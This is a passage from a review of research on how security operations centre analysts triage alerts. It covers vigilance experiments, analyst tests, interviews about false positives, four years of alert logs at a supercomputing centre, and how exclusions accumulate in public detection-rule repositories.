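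This shows that professional network defenders are subject to the vigilance decrement. It is weaker evidence about triage, because neither task requires people to judge whether an event is harmless. Guidetti and colleagues point out that people could do the task without security training, and that it leaves out eight of the eleven core skills that the US Department of Defense expects of network defence analysts. They also found only three tasks of this kind in the literature, all belonging to the US Air Force.

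The same researchers then built one for civilians, the Western Australian Cyber Defense Task, described in *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023). It spreads the work over three monitors. On one, participants watch for icons that flicker from green to red and report them to a senior analyst. On another, they rate how serious a threat each blacklisted security certificate poses. Participants got better over time in sessions that stayed at the hardest setting, and worse in sessions that went from the easiest setting to the hardest.

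Only the first kind of session isolates the effect of time. In the second, the task became harder while people grew more tired, so either could explain the decline. The improvement at a constant setting probably comes from practice, which may hide some fatigue. Cry Wolf participants also decided faster as they went on, and Layman and Roden could not tell whether the participants were learning or tiring. So there is good evidence that attention fades when people watch a screen for known signals, but little that analysts get worse at judging alerts during a shift.

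### A set procedure for first-line analysts

*Give Me Structure* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) tested a remedy at the Eindhoven Security Hub, a commercial SOC in the Netherlands. Ten first-line analysts, all interns from a university security programme who had just joined, each judged 80 alerts as "interesting", meaning worth escalating, or "not interesting". The alerts came from a pool of 200, including 22 from staged malware attacks. The later think-aloud study used a pool of the same size and mix, so the two studies probably share their alerts and are not fully independent evidence.

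Five analysts followed a procedure that three senior colleagues had agreed on. It has 13 steps, in four stages that match the four kinds of information in the later study:

1. Relevance: how specific the detection rule is, how old it is, and whether the customer pays for this kind of monitoring.
2. Other alerts: how often the same alert has fired before and with what result, and which other alerts involve the same machines.
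3. Context: related logs, the size and content of the traffic, what the target machine is for, and how it behaved afterwards.
4. Attack evidence: what the attack is, who the attacker is, whether the attack worked, and how much it matters to this customer.

The analysts using the procedure wrote an answer to every step on a worksheet but still reached their own verdicts, because the procedure sets no thresholds. The other five worked as usual.

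A senior analyst judged 50 of the 200 alerts, including all those from attacks, and these judgements served as the reference. Analysts who worked as usual agreed with the reference 82% of the time, against 92% for those who followed the procedure. The difference came entirely from the attack alerts, which analysts dismissed in 15 of 44 judgements without the procedure and 5 of 44 with it. On the harmless alerts, each group made three mistakes in 56 judgements.

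On the 50 reference alerts, the procedure appears to catch more attacks without increasing wrong escalations, but analysts who had it also escalated more of the remaining 150 alerts, which contained no staged attacks. They escalated 25 times in 300 judgements, compared with 15 in 300 for the other analysts. If all of those alerts were harmless, the procedure raised wrong escalations from about 5% to 8%. In signal detection terms, d' rose from about 2.0 to 2.6, meaning that analysts were better at telling attacks from harmless alerts, and the criterion became looser by about half a standard deviation, meaning that they needed less evidence to escalate.

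The analysts' written reasons help explain the misses. Analysts without the procedure typically dismissed an alert after a single step. One dismissed an alert about traffic to a server that controls infected machines because the exchange contained only 10 packets and the cut-off was "50", but that cut-off was for alerts about password guessing.

Two analysts dismissed an alert for possible Dridex, a banking trojan, because alerts based on JA3 (a fingerprint of how a program opens an encrypted connection) had so often been false. An analyst using the procedure also expected a false alarm, remarking that "JA3 is never interesting for us". But the procedure still made the analyst check surrounding alerts. This turned up another alert involving the same address, and the analyst escalated.

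Kersten and colleagues gave the procedure to the first five interns they hired and not to the next five, instead of assigning them at random. The first group also had extra training from a senior analyst, which may explain part of the gain. Three of the five analysts in the other group made 12 of its 15 mistakes on attack alerts, so a slightly different batch of interns could have changed the result considerably. The experiment did not measure how long analysts took, and a busy SOC may not have time for 13 steps on every alert. Analysts might also start filling in the worksheet after making up their minds, and Kersten and colleagues concede that the procedure would be hard to enforce outside an experiment.

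The procedure also treats some risky shortcuts as legitimate evidence. Analysts may count earlier "not interesting" verdicts as a sign that the new alert is harmless too, and they may decide not to escalate an attack that seems to have failed. But the procedure prevents them from stopping at the first such reason. In one case, it led an analyst to be cautious about a harmless scan. Nearly every step pointed to a harmless event, but the analyst escalated the alert for a colleague to check because they could not see how the target machine behaved.

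### How far this resembles a SOC

Attacks are far more common in these experiments than in real work. They made up 11% of the alerts in Eindhoven and at least 1% in the email study, whereas Yang and colleagues linked about 0.01% of alerts to a true attack at the SOC they measured. Experimenters cannot easily match that rate. A participant would see one attack in 10,000 alerts, which would take about 60 hours at the 21 seconds per alert of the slower Cry Wolf group. Measuring one person's miss rate from 20 attacks would take about 1,200 hours. A SOC could avoid this problem by planting staged attacks among its analysts' ordinary alerts for months, as Kersten and colleagues did on a small scale in a copy of the real environment.

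Most Cry Wolf participants were students. By Roden's count, 38 of the 52 were novices, and only ten answered at least five of seven basic networking questions correctly. Participants received course credit or a raffle ticket however well they did, so a miss or a wrong escalation had no consequences for them. In a SOC, each wrong escalation takes up a colleague's time, which probably makes analysts more reluctant to escalate. The Eindhoven interns, McIntire's defenders and the 12 analysts in a 2025 test did such work for a living.

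The most important difference between these experiments is what participants could look up. Cry Wolf gave them only a few fields and the playbook, so they could misread the evidence but could not stop looking too soon. The Eindhoven interns could search logs and other alerts, and the two groups differed mostly in whether they did. Knowledge of the particular network also matters. Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015) had novices and experts judge sequences of simulated network events, and Layman and Roden report that familiarity with the specific network helped accuracy more than general expertise did. Participants in these experiments could not phone a customer or look up a change ticket.

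| Pattern | What the experiments tested |
|---|---|
| 1. Resembles earlier harmless alerts | Not varied, but visible in the Eindhoven analysts' remarks about JA3 |
| 2. A control blocked the event | Not tested |
| 3. An empty search | Not tested; Cry Wolf offered nothing to search |
| 4. Less investigation before closing | Tested indirectly in Eindhoven, where making analysts do more steps cut the misses |
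| 5. No cause found | Not tested |
| 6. Many alerts, rare attacks | Tested in the email study, where people missed significantly more attacks at the lowest rate, and in Cry Wolf, where the 2023 results show no reliable difference in hit rate; the vigilance tasks tested time, not judgement |
| 7. Standing exclusions | Not tested; participants judged alerts one at a time and could not write rules |

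Pattern 2 would be easy to test. An experimenter could show two groups the same real alerts, add a line for one group saying that antivirus software had deleted the file, and compare how many alerts each group closed.

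## Interviews and tests with working analysts

Most of the alerts in the experiments were simulated or came from staged attacks, and the researchers mainly counted verdicts. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) asked analysts to judge real alerts from the analysts' own SOC and write down why they thought each one was true or false. Their literature search found only one earlier study that had asked SOC staff for both a verdict and a reason, and it had four participants.

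### Six real cases in thirty minutes

The unnamed SOC is in German-speaking Europe. In April 2025, 12 of its full-time analysts volunteered. Most had worked in IT for more than ten years, but none had been a SOC analyst for more than three years, and four had done the job for less than six months. They worked alone, with their usual SIEM, case system and asset database, which records what each machine is for and who owns it. They could not use AI tools, which the SOC did not routinely use anyway.

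Each analyst had 30 minutes for six cases. The cases had come up in ordinary work some weeks earlier, and the researchers had checked the cause of each against the SOC's incident records. The analysts did not know how many were true positives, but had to label each case a true or a false positive and explain the verdict in their own words.

| Case | What set off the alerts | Researchers' label | Right verdicts, of 12 | Correct explanations |
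|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A scheduled scan by the organisation's own vulnerability scanner | False | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | Developers' traffic that a firewall rule expressly allows | False | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | A machine trying to reach a server that controls malware, which a security tool blocked | True | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | About 31,500 log entries in a day from Windows checks on whether a machine is online | False | 9 | 2 |
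| 5 | Repeated network packets from a device on unstable Wi-Fi | False | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | A malicious PowerShell script, which antivirus-type software quarantined | True | 10 | 4 |

The analysts got 60 of the 72 verdicts (83%) right. On the two real alerts, they were right 19 times out of 24, called the alert false four times and left one answer blank. On the four false alerts, they were right 41 times out of 48, called the alert real five times and left two answers blank. Excluding blanks, they missed about one real alert in six and raised about one false alert in nine. With so few errors, the difference between the two rates could easily be chance.

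Moosmann and colleagues compare this with a 2024 test by Kersten and colleagues, in which four analysts judged ten alerts each while thinking aloud. They got 36 of 40 right, and three of the four errors were on alerts that should have been escalated. They took a median of ten minutes per alert, twice the time available in the Moosmann study.

The miss rate doesn't carry over directly to daily work. A third of the cases were real, far more than in any SOC. The analysts also couldn't ask each other for help, although 92% said they consult colleagues when unsure and only a third said they would open a ticket and pass the case on. These questionnaire figures are approximate, because some percentages in the same set could not have come from 12 people. But they suggest that analysts usually ask a colleague when in doubt.

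### Blocked attacks

In both true cases, a security tool had already stopped the activity when the analyst saw the alert. Case 3 is particularly useful because the laboratory experiments never tested whether a block leads people to dismiss an attack. In this case, a machine inside the network had looked up the name of a server known to control malware. The security system answered with a false address (a DNS sinkhole), so the machine never reached the attacker. Somebody still needs to find out what on the machine tried to contact the server. Three of the 12 analysts called the alert false.

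The researchers do not publish those three analysts' reasons, but when they describe their three weakest participants, they quote a revealing explanation, "action was prevented, it is OK", without saying which case it was about. One of these weakest participants handed in answers after 18 minutes with high confidence and had not looked at details such as addresses and domains.

Security tools had blocked something only in cases 3, 5 and 6. In the results for each participant, the three weakest gave only one "false" verdict on those cases, and it was on case 3. If the remark was a reason for dismissing an alert, it was therefore most likely about case 3, the machine that was trying to contact the malware server, and would be a direct example of an analyst treating a block as the end of an attack. One remark can't show how common the habit is, and no comparison group saw the same alert without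 the block.

Some analysts judged blocked attacks correctly without understanding them. For case 6, one analyst wrote that the software on the machine had recognised the tool as malicious. The researchers rejected this answer because it would be true of any alert from that software. For case 3, some analysts copied the alert's name or the SIEM's output into the answer box. These analysts reached the right verdict by trusting the security software, so they would have no way to notice when it was wrong.

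The researchers quote another explanation of case 6 approvingly. The analyst noticed a hacking tool's name and a strange user, and concluded that the script came from a penetration test. If so, the alert was a benign true positive, but the analyst could only label it true or false. The exercise therefore measured whether analysts could sort alerts into two classes, which is not quite the same as whether they would have closed or escalated them.

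### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Only 22 of the 60 right verdicts came with a correct explanation. Another 35 came with a wrong or vague one, and three with none. The paper gives the share of correct explanations as 39% in its abstract, based on the 57 explanations written for right verdicts, and as 37% in its results, based on all 60 right verdicts. Including the nine explanations written for wrong verdicts lowers the share to 33%. The table of individual results marks 23 explanations as correct, one more than the text, which is probably a slip.

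The verdicts alone are weak evidence of whether the analysts understood what they saw, because someone who answered "false" to all six cases without reading them would have scored 67%. A correct explanation is better evidence because it is harder to produce by luck.

In case 2, eleven analysts correctly called the alerts false, but only one gave the right reason, "developer test". Another wrote "download Ubuntu", referring to a version of Linux. This wasn't strictly incorrect, but the SOC treats such downloads as true positives because they can hide malicious activity. That reason should have led the analyst to investigate further, and the verdict was right only because of a firewall rule the analyst did not mention. If the same analyst later sees a download that no rule allows, the analyst will close that alert too by the same reasoning. This is the fifth of the seven patterns, a verdict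 without a cause, and in this case it occurred mostly in correct answers.

The analysts may have understood more than they wrote. They had little time, and some may not be used to explaining themselves in writing, as Moosmann and colleagues concede. The standard was also strict, because an explanation had to show why the alert had fired or help another analyst. "Everything is normal" did not count. Three reviewers coded the answers and initially agreed on 82% of them. One reviewer, who had no contact with the SOC's own reviewer, thought even "developer test" was too vague, so by that standard case 2 might have had no correct explanations.

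Case 4 has a more serious problem. Windows machines routinely request a page from a Microsoft address to check that they are online, and the researchers label the case a trivial false positive. But in a footnote, they call the alert "a true alarm" and say that the machine generating this traffic should never have produced it. The table of cases lists the source as a load balancer, a machine that spreads traffic over several servers.

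If the footnote is right about the label, the nine analysts who called the alert false were wrong and the other three were right. Overall accuracy then falls from 83% to 75%, and the share of real alerts that the analysts missed rises from about one in six to more than one in three. The traffic may instead have been harmless but come from a badly configured machine, which would be worth fixing even though there was no attacker. Neither of the paper's two labels fits such an alert. Either way, the miss rate in this test depends heavily on how the researchers classified one case, as it probably did in Cry Wolf.

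### Information that was there all along

In a questionnaire after the exercise, participants often said they had lacked information, such as what a system was for, who owned an address or which port was involved. Nearly all of this was in the logs or the asset database. Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the analysts struggled to find and filter it under time pressure.

The test can't separate a lack of skill from a lack of time. Most participants said 30 minutes was too short, although two disagreed, and the one who finished in 18 minutes was among the weakest. An analyst may in any case mistake a failed search for an absence of evidence. If a machine's owner isn't listed in the first place the analyst looks, they may decide that nobody recorded it, when the record is on the next screen.

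Some alerts seemed harder to judge than others. Case 4 involved more than 31,000 log entries, and participants were unsure which ones mattered. Many explained the regular traffic but ignored the Microsoft address that would have identified it. In case 5, the clues were spread across several fields. Everyone got case 1 right, where the scanner had a recognisable identity. But even the gap between 12 right answers in case 1 and nine in case 3 would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the two cases were equally hard, so the evidence that some alerts are harder is only suggestive.

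Moosmann and colleagues say that their three best participants used several log fields, compared the SIEM with the asset database and looked for related events. This is plausible and agrees with the Eindhoven experiment, where a set procedure made analysts check more and miss less. But in the detailed results, a fourth analyst also judged all six cases correctly and wrote as many correct explanations as two of the three. Participants who were confident or had long experience in IT did not reliably give good explanations. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasons, and another who rated their own SOC skills as low wrote several good ones.

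### What "99% false positives" means

An analyst could settle case 2 only by knowing what developers in that organisation are allowed to do. This kind of knowledge is also the main theme of the interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues. They surveyed 20 practitioners online and used the answers to plan longer interviews with 21. Five of the seven SOCs in the interviews were outside providers, and five were in the UK. The interviews lasted about an hour, usually with two interviewers. The researchers coded the transcripts with a list of themes, adding to it as they went, and found no new themes after the nineteenth interview.

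The researchers recruited through senior managers, who helped choose the participants, so the sample was not random. More importantly, the researchers asked people how they validate alerts but did not check their verdicts. The results are good evidence of what analysts believe about their alerts and how they reason, but not of how often they are right.

The 99% in the paper's title comes from a lead analyst at an outside provider, who said "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" and added that the team still had to look at them. This was one person's impression, and survey respondents' estimates varied widely. One said that one in every 100 alerts they investigated was an actual threat, while another said that 50 in 200 were legitimate.

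Alahmadi and colleagues say that most of the 99% are benign triggers. They base this on other interviewees' descriptions, especially those of an incident responder in Bulgaria who said from experience that benign triggers were usually very common. One engineer said that an alert counts as a false positive if the customer already knows about the activity, so the detection tool may have worked correctly in every such case.

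The survey answers are consistent with the idea that people can be tired of a tool's alerts without thinking it detects attacks badly. Fourteen of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and two disagreed. But only six agreed that current intrusion detection systems are inadequate at detecting attacks, while seven disagreed and seven were neutral.

An analyst may need only a glance at the data to dismiss an alert from a faulty rule, but a benign trigger needs a closer look. Analysts who call both false positives may give benign triggers the same quick glance. Using that label might also lead them to trust a working tool less, as the cry-wolf theory describes, though none of the interviews tested this.

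### How analysts recognise the harmless

Interviewees judged an alert mainly by comparing it with what is normal for the organisation. In the survey, 58% said they use their knowledge of regular network activity to process alerts, while 47% said they go by the severity rating. One senior analyst first works out where a customer is based and what hours it keeps, because he or she was once misled by a network that went silent on a Friday when nobody was at work. The manager at an outside provider described asking customers whether they had changed a server that had "gone quiet". Customers often did not know and had to check.

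Analysts inside an organisation can get such answers more easily. The head of security at one internal SOC said an analyst there can turn round and ask the manager, who sits about a metre away. One lead analyst at an outside provider said an analyst is "pretty blind" without seeing the traffic itself, some of which is encrypted.

Analysts also put more trust in alerts from rules that combine evidence from several systems, particularly rules they wrote themselves for a specific network. They have much less trust in commercial products whose alerts come with one generic sentence of explanation and whose logic is secret. This is reasonable, since an analyst who can't see why an alert fired can't check it. But these alerts can still be real, and analysts may be more sceptical of an attack that only such a product detects than they would be if their own rule had detected it.

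Knowledge of the environment helps analysts avoid needless investigations, but it also gives them more harmless explanations to choose from. For example, an analyst who knows that an office closes on Fridays can explain why its logs stop that day. An intruder who switches off logging would also make the logs stop, and might well do it on a day when nobody is in the office. Knowing the office's schedule makes the harmless explanation more likely but doesn't confirm it.

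The interviewees' stories of local knowledge were about alarms that turned out to be harmless, such as the office that closed on Fridays. Analysts would be expected to remember such cases whether or not local knowledge sometimes misleads them. Customers explain harmless events when analysts investigate them, but usually nobody tells analysts when their knowledge of a customer has led them to close a real alert.

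### Why some SOCs do not complain about false positives

Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) reached a seemingly opposite result in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*. They interviewed eight analysts and ten managers from six industries, and 15 of the 18 said false positives were not a major issue for their SOC. The paper's introduction says none of the 18 considered false positives a major issue, but its detailed results list one analyst and two managers who reported a high rate of them.

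Alahmadi and colleagues suspected that the two groups of practitioners meant different things by "false positive". This probably explains only part of the contradiction, because Kokulu and colleagues define the term as legitimate activity that a system reports as malicious, which includes benign triggers. The two teams also asked about different things. Alahmadi and colleagues asked whether tools often produce false positives and whether the number of alerts is overwhelming, whereas Kokulu and colleagues' 18 interviewees said whether false positives were a serious problem. An analyst who easily closes 200 harmless alerts a day can truthfully say that there are many and that they are not a serious problem.

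The larger number of managers in the 2019 interviews doesn't explain the result either. Two of the ten managers complained, compared with one of the eight analysts, although managers might be expected to mind the alerts less because they don't have to close them. With numbers this small, that shows only that the analysts were not obviously unhappier.

All the participants corrected false positives by hand as they came across them, which they called tuning. One manager said that he could eliminate every false positive, "but I am going to miss some of the true positives". A team may find false positives manageable because it is good at telling them from real attacks, or because it has silenced many of the rules that produced them. Its staff would give the same answer in an interview either way, because silenced rules don't produce alerts for them to complain about.

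Analysts and managers agree more about what their SOCs lack. The most common complaint in the 2019 interviews, from 71% of analysts and 60% of managers, was that the SOC did not know enough about the organisation's devices and networks. One manager at an outside provider had no full list of the customer's equipment, and another had received alerts from devices that were never part of the agreement. A university SOC could not keep a complete list because students and researchers constantly brought their own machines, so it identified who had logged in instead.

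These gaps make benign triggers hard to resolve. The analysts Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed complained about the alerts, while those in the other study complained about not knowing the network, but both groups may have been describing the same difficulty. An analyst who does not know what a machine is for can easily suggest a harmless explanation for an alert but will struggle to check it.

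### What analysts gain by closing

For *Humans Are Dynamic — Our Tools Should Be Too*, Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues (2017) had five students with computer science backgrounds train with an anthropologist and take jobs in security operations centers (SOCs). Over four years, they worked in two university SOCs and three corporate ones. The students expected urgent detective work but found the job boring. Within weeks, the first fieldworker was burned out from matching log entries about malware by hand, which took about ten minutes per event for at least 15 events a day.

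The researchers combine such experiences in a portrait of an analyst they call Adam. The number of events he closes in a day is his "trophy book", so he sees little reason to spend long on any of them. When he started, he tried to investigate, but he repeatedly lacked access to the systems he needed. Now he closes the easy events and escalates anything that requires real work. Late in his shift he sees an alert that interests him. One search times out, another finds nothing, and he goes home. Because Adam is a composite, the scene shows what the fieldworkers thought was typical rather than a particular event.

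Counting the alerts an analyst finishes each day rewards the quickest way to finish each one. When Adam can't explain an alert, the quickest way is to escalate it, so a daily count doesn't necessarily make analysts miss attacks that look strange. It is more likely to make them miss attacks that look ordinary, such as a script running under an administrator's account, because they already have a plausible harmless explanation and checking it takes time without adding to their count.

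SOCs collect metrics partly to justify their budgets. Sundaramurthy and colleagues describe managers who, besides protecting the organisation, have to show its leadership that the SOC is worth paying for, and who use metrics to do so. Alahmadi and colleagues also write that some SOCs judge analysts by the tickets they close, but they cite earlier fieldwork by Sundaramurthy's group for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

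Managers interviewed by Kokulu and colleagues listed tickets per analyst, average time to close an incident and the number of open incidents among the performance measures for their security operations centers (SOCs). None of the measures they listed counts real attacks that an analyst closed as harmless. Half of the analysts thought their SOC's measures were ineffective, compared with 10% of the managers. One analyst said that counting events mainly makes a SOC look as though it is improving.

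Time targets count delays in recognising an attack, but they too most likely leave out attacks that analysts dismiss, because nobody records these as attacks. One manager's SOC had to stop the most urgent attacks within 30 minutes and the next two levels within one and two hours. It met its targets 87% of the time, but he said he was not happy with this and wanted more automation.

Outside providers face pressure both to escalate alerts and to close them. An engineer at one provider told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts are afraid not to report something to the customer, so they report a lot "to be on the safe side". The researchers attribute this partly to the fear of fines, but the one remark they quote about fines concerns systems becoming unavailable, which is a reason to be careful about blocking. A provider that only monitors and notifies can also leave the customer to investigate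 a wrong escalation.

Customers eventually push back. The manager of another provider described reviewing past tickets with customers and hearing that they "sort of want to know about this but we sort of don't". The provider then adjusts the alerts to what the customer will tolerate. An analyst who escalates too much may therefore lead the provider to weaken a rule, and a real attack that the old rule would have caught might later set off no alert. None of these studies compared how many real alerts providers and internal teams miss, so they don't show which pressure has more effect.

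Long exposure to such work may also affect judgement. Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues write in *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* that burnout leads analysts to make poor judgements about security events. They say this when introducing the problem, but their fieldwork, six months in a corporate SOC, examined the causes of burnout rather than its effects. In their account, analysts with few skills get little freedom, so they do only routine work and learn nothing that would earn them more freedom. That could leave them unable to recognise an unusual attack even when well rested.

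The fieldworkers tried to break this cycle with a simple tool that collected the basic facts about each malware alert, such as the machine, its user and whom to contact. It cut this job from ten minutes to ten seconds, and they report that this left analysts time for harder questions, as intended. But when the SOC's manager saw how easy the tool was, he also gave malware alerts to a compliance analyst, who did not feel competent to handle them and found the tool too technical. The fieldworkers then redesigned the tool so that everyone in the SOC could use it.

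## What alert logs and detection-rule repositories record

The tests and interviews depend on what a few dozen analysts did under observation or remembered afterwards. Alert logs cover years of ordinary work, and public collections of detection rules keep a dated copy of every change. Researchers can use these records to learn how much harmless activity a SOC deals with and how its rules change, but identifying the real attacks that someone dismissed is much harder.

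### Four years of network alerts

Yang and colleagues worked with the SOC of the Illinois supercomputing centre where an attacker broke into a database server in November 2021. The SOC's nine members protect thousands of servers with more than 17,000 users. The researchers collected 115.6 million alerts from April 2018 to July 2022, with a gap of a few months in 2020. All of them came from Zeek, a widely used open-source network monitor, so the data excludes alerts from software on individual machines.

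The SOC received about 135,000 of these alerts a day until August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020. By then it had refined its rules and installed a router that automatically blocks the addresses behind certain alerts. The router handled 45% of the alerts, which left nearly 14,000 a day. Even if all nine members had spent eight hours every day on these, each would have had 19 seconds per alert, so the team cannot have studied most of them individually.

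For the period with the router, the researchers sorted all 14.4 million alerts by cause:

| Cause | Alerts | Share | How the researchers decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| True attack | 1,114 | 0.01% | The addresses and the day match a confirmed attack |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% | The router blocked the address, and nothing showed the activity to be harmless |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% | The alert matches a list or rule for harmless activity |
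| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% | None of the above |

To find the alerts from true attacks, the researchers started from the SOC's forensic reports, which describe 227 successful attacks since 2002. Eleven of these attacks fell within the period of the alert data. For each one, the researchers searched that day's alerts for the addresses of the attacker and of the machines the attacker had taken over.

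The 0.01% figure is based on only three attacks, and 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts came from one of them, the database break-in. That attacker used the captured server to scan other networks and guess passwords, which sets off many alerts. Even so, an analyst didn't recognise the attack and cut the server off until more than three hours after the first alert. The other two attacks produced 13 alerts between them. In one, somebody used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency and set off a single alert on a day with almost 25,000 alerts. The overall percentage doesn't show that analysts may get a thousand chances to notice one attack and only one chance to notice another.

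The 49% for benign triggers comes from a later review, not from analysts' closures. The researchers and two SOC analysts went through each type of alert and listed harmless sources, such as the centre's own scanners, the outside firms that test its defences, and old systems that are hard to change. They counted only alerts with clear evidence of a harmless cause, so by their definition 49% is a minimum.

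But the definition is broad enough to include logging failures, which do not look like an attack and made up more than a third of the benign triggers. Leaving out all the purely informational alerts lowers the share to about 30%. More than another third of the benign triggers came from the outside testers, mostly in connection with a single flaw in Log4j in early 2022, so the share might well have been different in another year.

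The 27% figure for failed attempts depends on the router. About two in five of the alerts it acted on were benign triggers, which the researchers excluded. The most persistent "attacker" they found, active on 573 days, was an undocumented test scanner that a member of the SOC had set up outside the network.

A failed attempt may also be an early step in an attack that later succeeds. About a month before the database break-in, the same attacker scanned at least 175 machines, including the one later captured, and set off five alerts. The researchers matched alerts to attacks only within the same day, so those five are not among the 1,114.

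### Missed attacks

Four of the 11 attacks set off no relevant alert in Zeek. The intruders used existing accounts, and some of them did things that a network monitor is unlikely to detect, such as stealing credentials or meeting notes or sending a few phishing emails. Account owners discovered two of these attacks, and the SOC learned of the other two from other parties or tools, such as a mailing list for network administrators. After one of the four, a case of cryptocurrency mining, the SOC wrote new rules for such behaviour, and an alert exposed a later miner.

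These four are failures of detection. The SOC detected the other seven attacks through Zeek. Its analysts may still have dismissed real intrusions during the four years, because the researchers could match alerts only to attacks that the SOC had found. If an analyst closes an alert about an intruder and nobody discovers the intrusion another way, nobody writes a forensic report, and the alert ends up among the benign triggers, the failed attempts or the unknowns. Yang and colleagues say that the unknown group may include attacks the SOC missed.

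If one in 100,000 of the unknown alerts came from an intruder nobody noticed, that would be 34 alerts. The two quieter attacks produced 13 alerts between them, so at that rate 34 alerts would represent about five attacks, more than the three the SOC knew of in that period.

The same problem weakens two encouraging findings. The SOC discovered 63 of 96 attacks on the day they began, including nearly all the attacks since 2011, but an attack that nobody discovered has no discovery date and is not counted. The three attacks of the later period also set off unusually rare combinations of alerts. If attacks generally do this, analysts who close an alert because it resembles earlier harmless ones would seldom be wrong. It is equally possible that the SOC mostly finds the attacks that look unusual.

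Analysts can follow that habit only when an alert has a precedent. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on a language-model system for tracing attacks, reports that more than half of 596 randomly chosen alerts at one SOC had never occurred before, while others recurred for more than a week.

The Illinois SOC's average of 53 days to investigate an attack measures a different delay, from the discovery of the attack to the end of the inquiry. The average covers 28 attacks after 2016 with usable dates, and the longest investigation took 253 days. The intruder may no longer be inside during an investigation. After the database break-in, for example, the SOC isolated the server within hours but did not create the copy it needed for forensic work until six weeks later.

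Slow inquiries make closed alerts harder to recheck because the centre keeps its connection logs for only two years. Zeek also merges many scanning alerts into one without listing the machines scanned, so only 52% of the alerts in the later period included their target. Anyone rechecking a closed alert from three years earlier would have little evidence to work with.

Records of analysts' verdicts include their mistakes. *ADR* (2026) describes a security system that monitors AI agents inside a company. Analysts labeled 34% of the sessions sent to them for review as true positives, 17% as true positives but not malicious, and 49% as false positives. Any real attack that an analyst misjudged as harmless is in one of the last two groups, and a model trained on these labels would learn the mistake too.

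### From one closure to a standing exclusion

An alert that an analyst closes by mistake at least leaves an entry that somebody could reopen. The seventh pattern, in which a closure turns into a standing exclusion, removes even that. In the night-script example, it could happen like this:

1. An analyst closes the alert about the administrator's encoded command as benign, and colleagues do the same each time it returns.
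2. After a few weeks, one of them asks the engineers who maintain the rules to stop the alert.
3. An engineer adds an exclusion, so the rule no longer fires for that account on that server.
4. An intruder who has the administrator's password runs an encoded command there at night. The command matches the rule, but it also matches the exclusion, so no alert appears.
5. Nobody closes anything, so there is nothing for a reviewer to sample and nothing to make the engineers reconsider.

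How easily an intruder can fit the exclusion depends on how the engineer wrote it:

| The exclusion covers | What an intruder needs in order to fit it |
|---|---|
| An account | The account's password or a session already logged in |
| A server | Access to that server |
| A program's file name, in any folder | A program renamed to match |
| A folder that ordinary users can write to | A file placed in that folder |
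| A protected system folder | Administrator rights, to place a file there |

### Who changes the rules, and on what evidence

*Alert Alchemy* (Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 17 people who had the authority to develop or change network detection rules at nine organisations that monitor networks for clients or for themselves. In some organisations, an analyst in the SOC who sees the alerts decides on the rules. In others, someone outside the SOC decides, for example someone who works near the staff who study new threats. Colleagues often review each other's changes.

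Teams that buy their rules can in practice only leave a rule on or switch it off, because the vendor's next update undoes any edit. The paper describes in detail views on bought rules from five organisations, and interviewees at all five complained of noise. One of these SOCs switches off rules that flood it with alerts, and so loses whatever those rules would have detected. An analyst at another SOC said the team would turn off a rule that "doesn't let us sleep at night".

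All 17 interviewees judged a rule partly by how many alerts it produces, and 16 partly by its false positives. Only three named missed attacks as a main concern. Seven of the 17 worked for the same company, which makes their agreement weaker evidence, but the difference is still large.

The three were an incident responder, a SOC manager and an analyst with six months' experience. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that the new analyst had not yet learned to think like the others, and that the responder worried about missed attacks because responders have to handle them. The second explanation also accounts for the other 14, most of whom run a SOC and deal with its noise every day.

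One analyst said that a team tests a new rule by running it on the traffic of several of the team's biggest customers. If nothing sets the rule off, the team assumes it is probably well written and puts it into use. This is a sensible test for noise, but a rule that can't match anything because of a mistake would also pass. An analyst may similarly treat an empty search as proof that an alert is harmless.

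Fifteen interviewees judged a rule set as a whole by whether it covered the relevant threats, and one said the team would accept a rule that is wrong half the time if the threat is serious. Checking coverage is unlikely to reveal the effect of an exclusion, though, because the rule is still in the set. The organisations also had almost no way of using missed attacks to revise their rules.

The improvement interviewees mentioned most often, in six of the 17 interviews, was better documentation of the rules, including past changes. Without it, an engineer who finds an old exclusion struggles to judge whether it is still needed.

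### How exclusions build up

Companies keep their detection rules secret because an attacker could learn from them what the company cannot detect. Researchers therefore study public collections. One of the largest belongs to the Sigma project, whose contributors write rules in a common format that works with many SIEM products.

In *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, Long and Evans (2026) reconstructed the histories of 6,859 rules from Sigma and from a second collection maintained by the software company Splunk. Maintainers changed the detection logic of about 56% of the rules at least once. One Splunk rule for suspicious PowerShell launches went unchanged for ten quarters before a maintainer excluded anything under the folder of a common software-deployment tool.

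Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, used the Sigma part of these data to count exclusions. They analysed 8,234 changes to the logic of 2,355 rules over the nine years to April 2026. Their program compares the conditions a rule looks for, and the conditions that stop it from firing, before and after each change. If only the second set grew, the program counts an exclusion as added.

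It also counts a new entry in an existing list of exceptions, which made up 31% of the additions. In November 2021, for example, a maintainer added one line to a rule that detects programs stealing passwords from a computer's memory, and changed nothing else in the file. Since then the rule has not fired for one Windows program.

Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended with more than they started with and 37 with fewer. The average number of exclusions per rule rose from less than 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026.

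The ratio is less alarming than it sounds, because an exclusion can't be withdrawn before it is added, so a young collection will always show more additions. How long exclusions last is more informative. Dhananjeyan and U estimate that 90% are still in force after a year and 87% after three years. Most withdrawals happen within the first year, and some are only changes in spelling, including all three withdrawals among the 27 exclusions in one rule's history.

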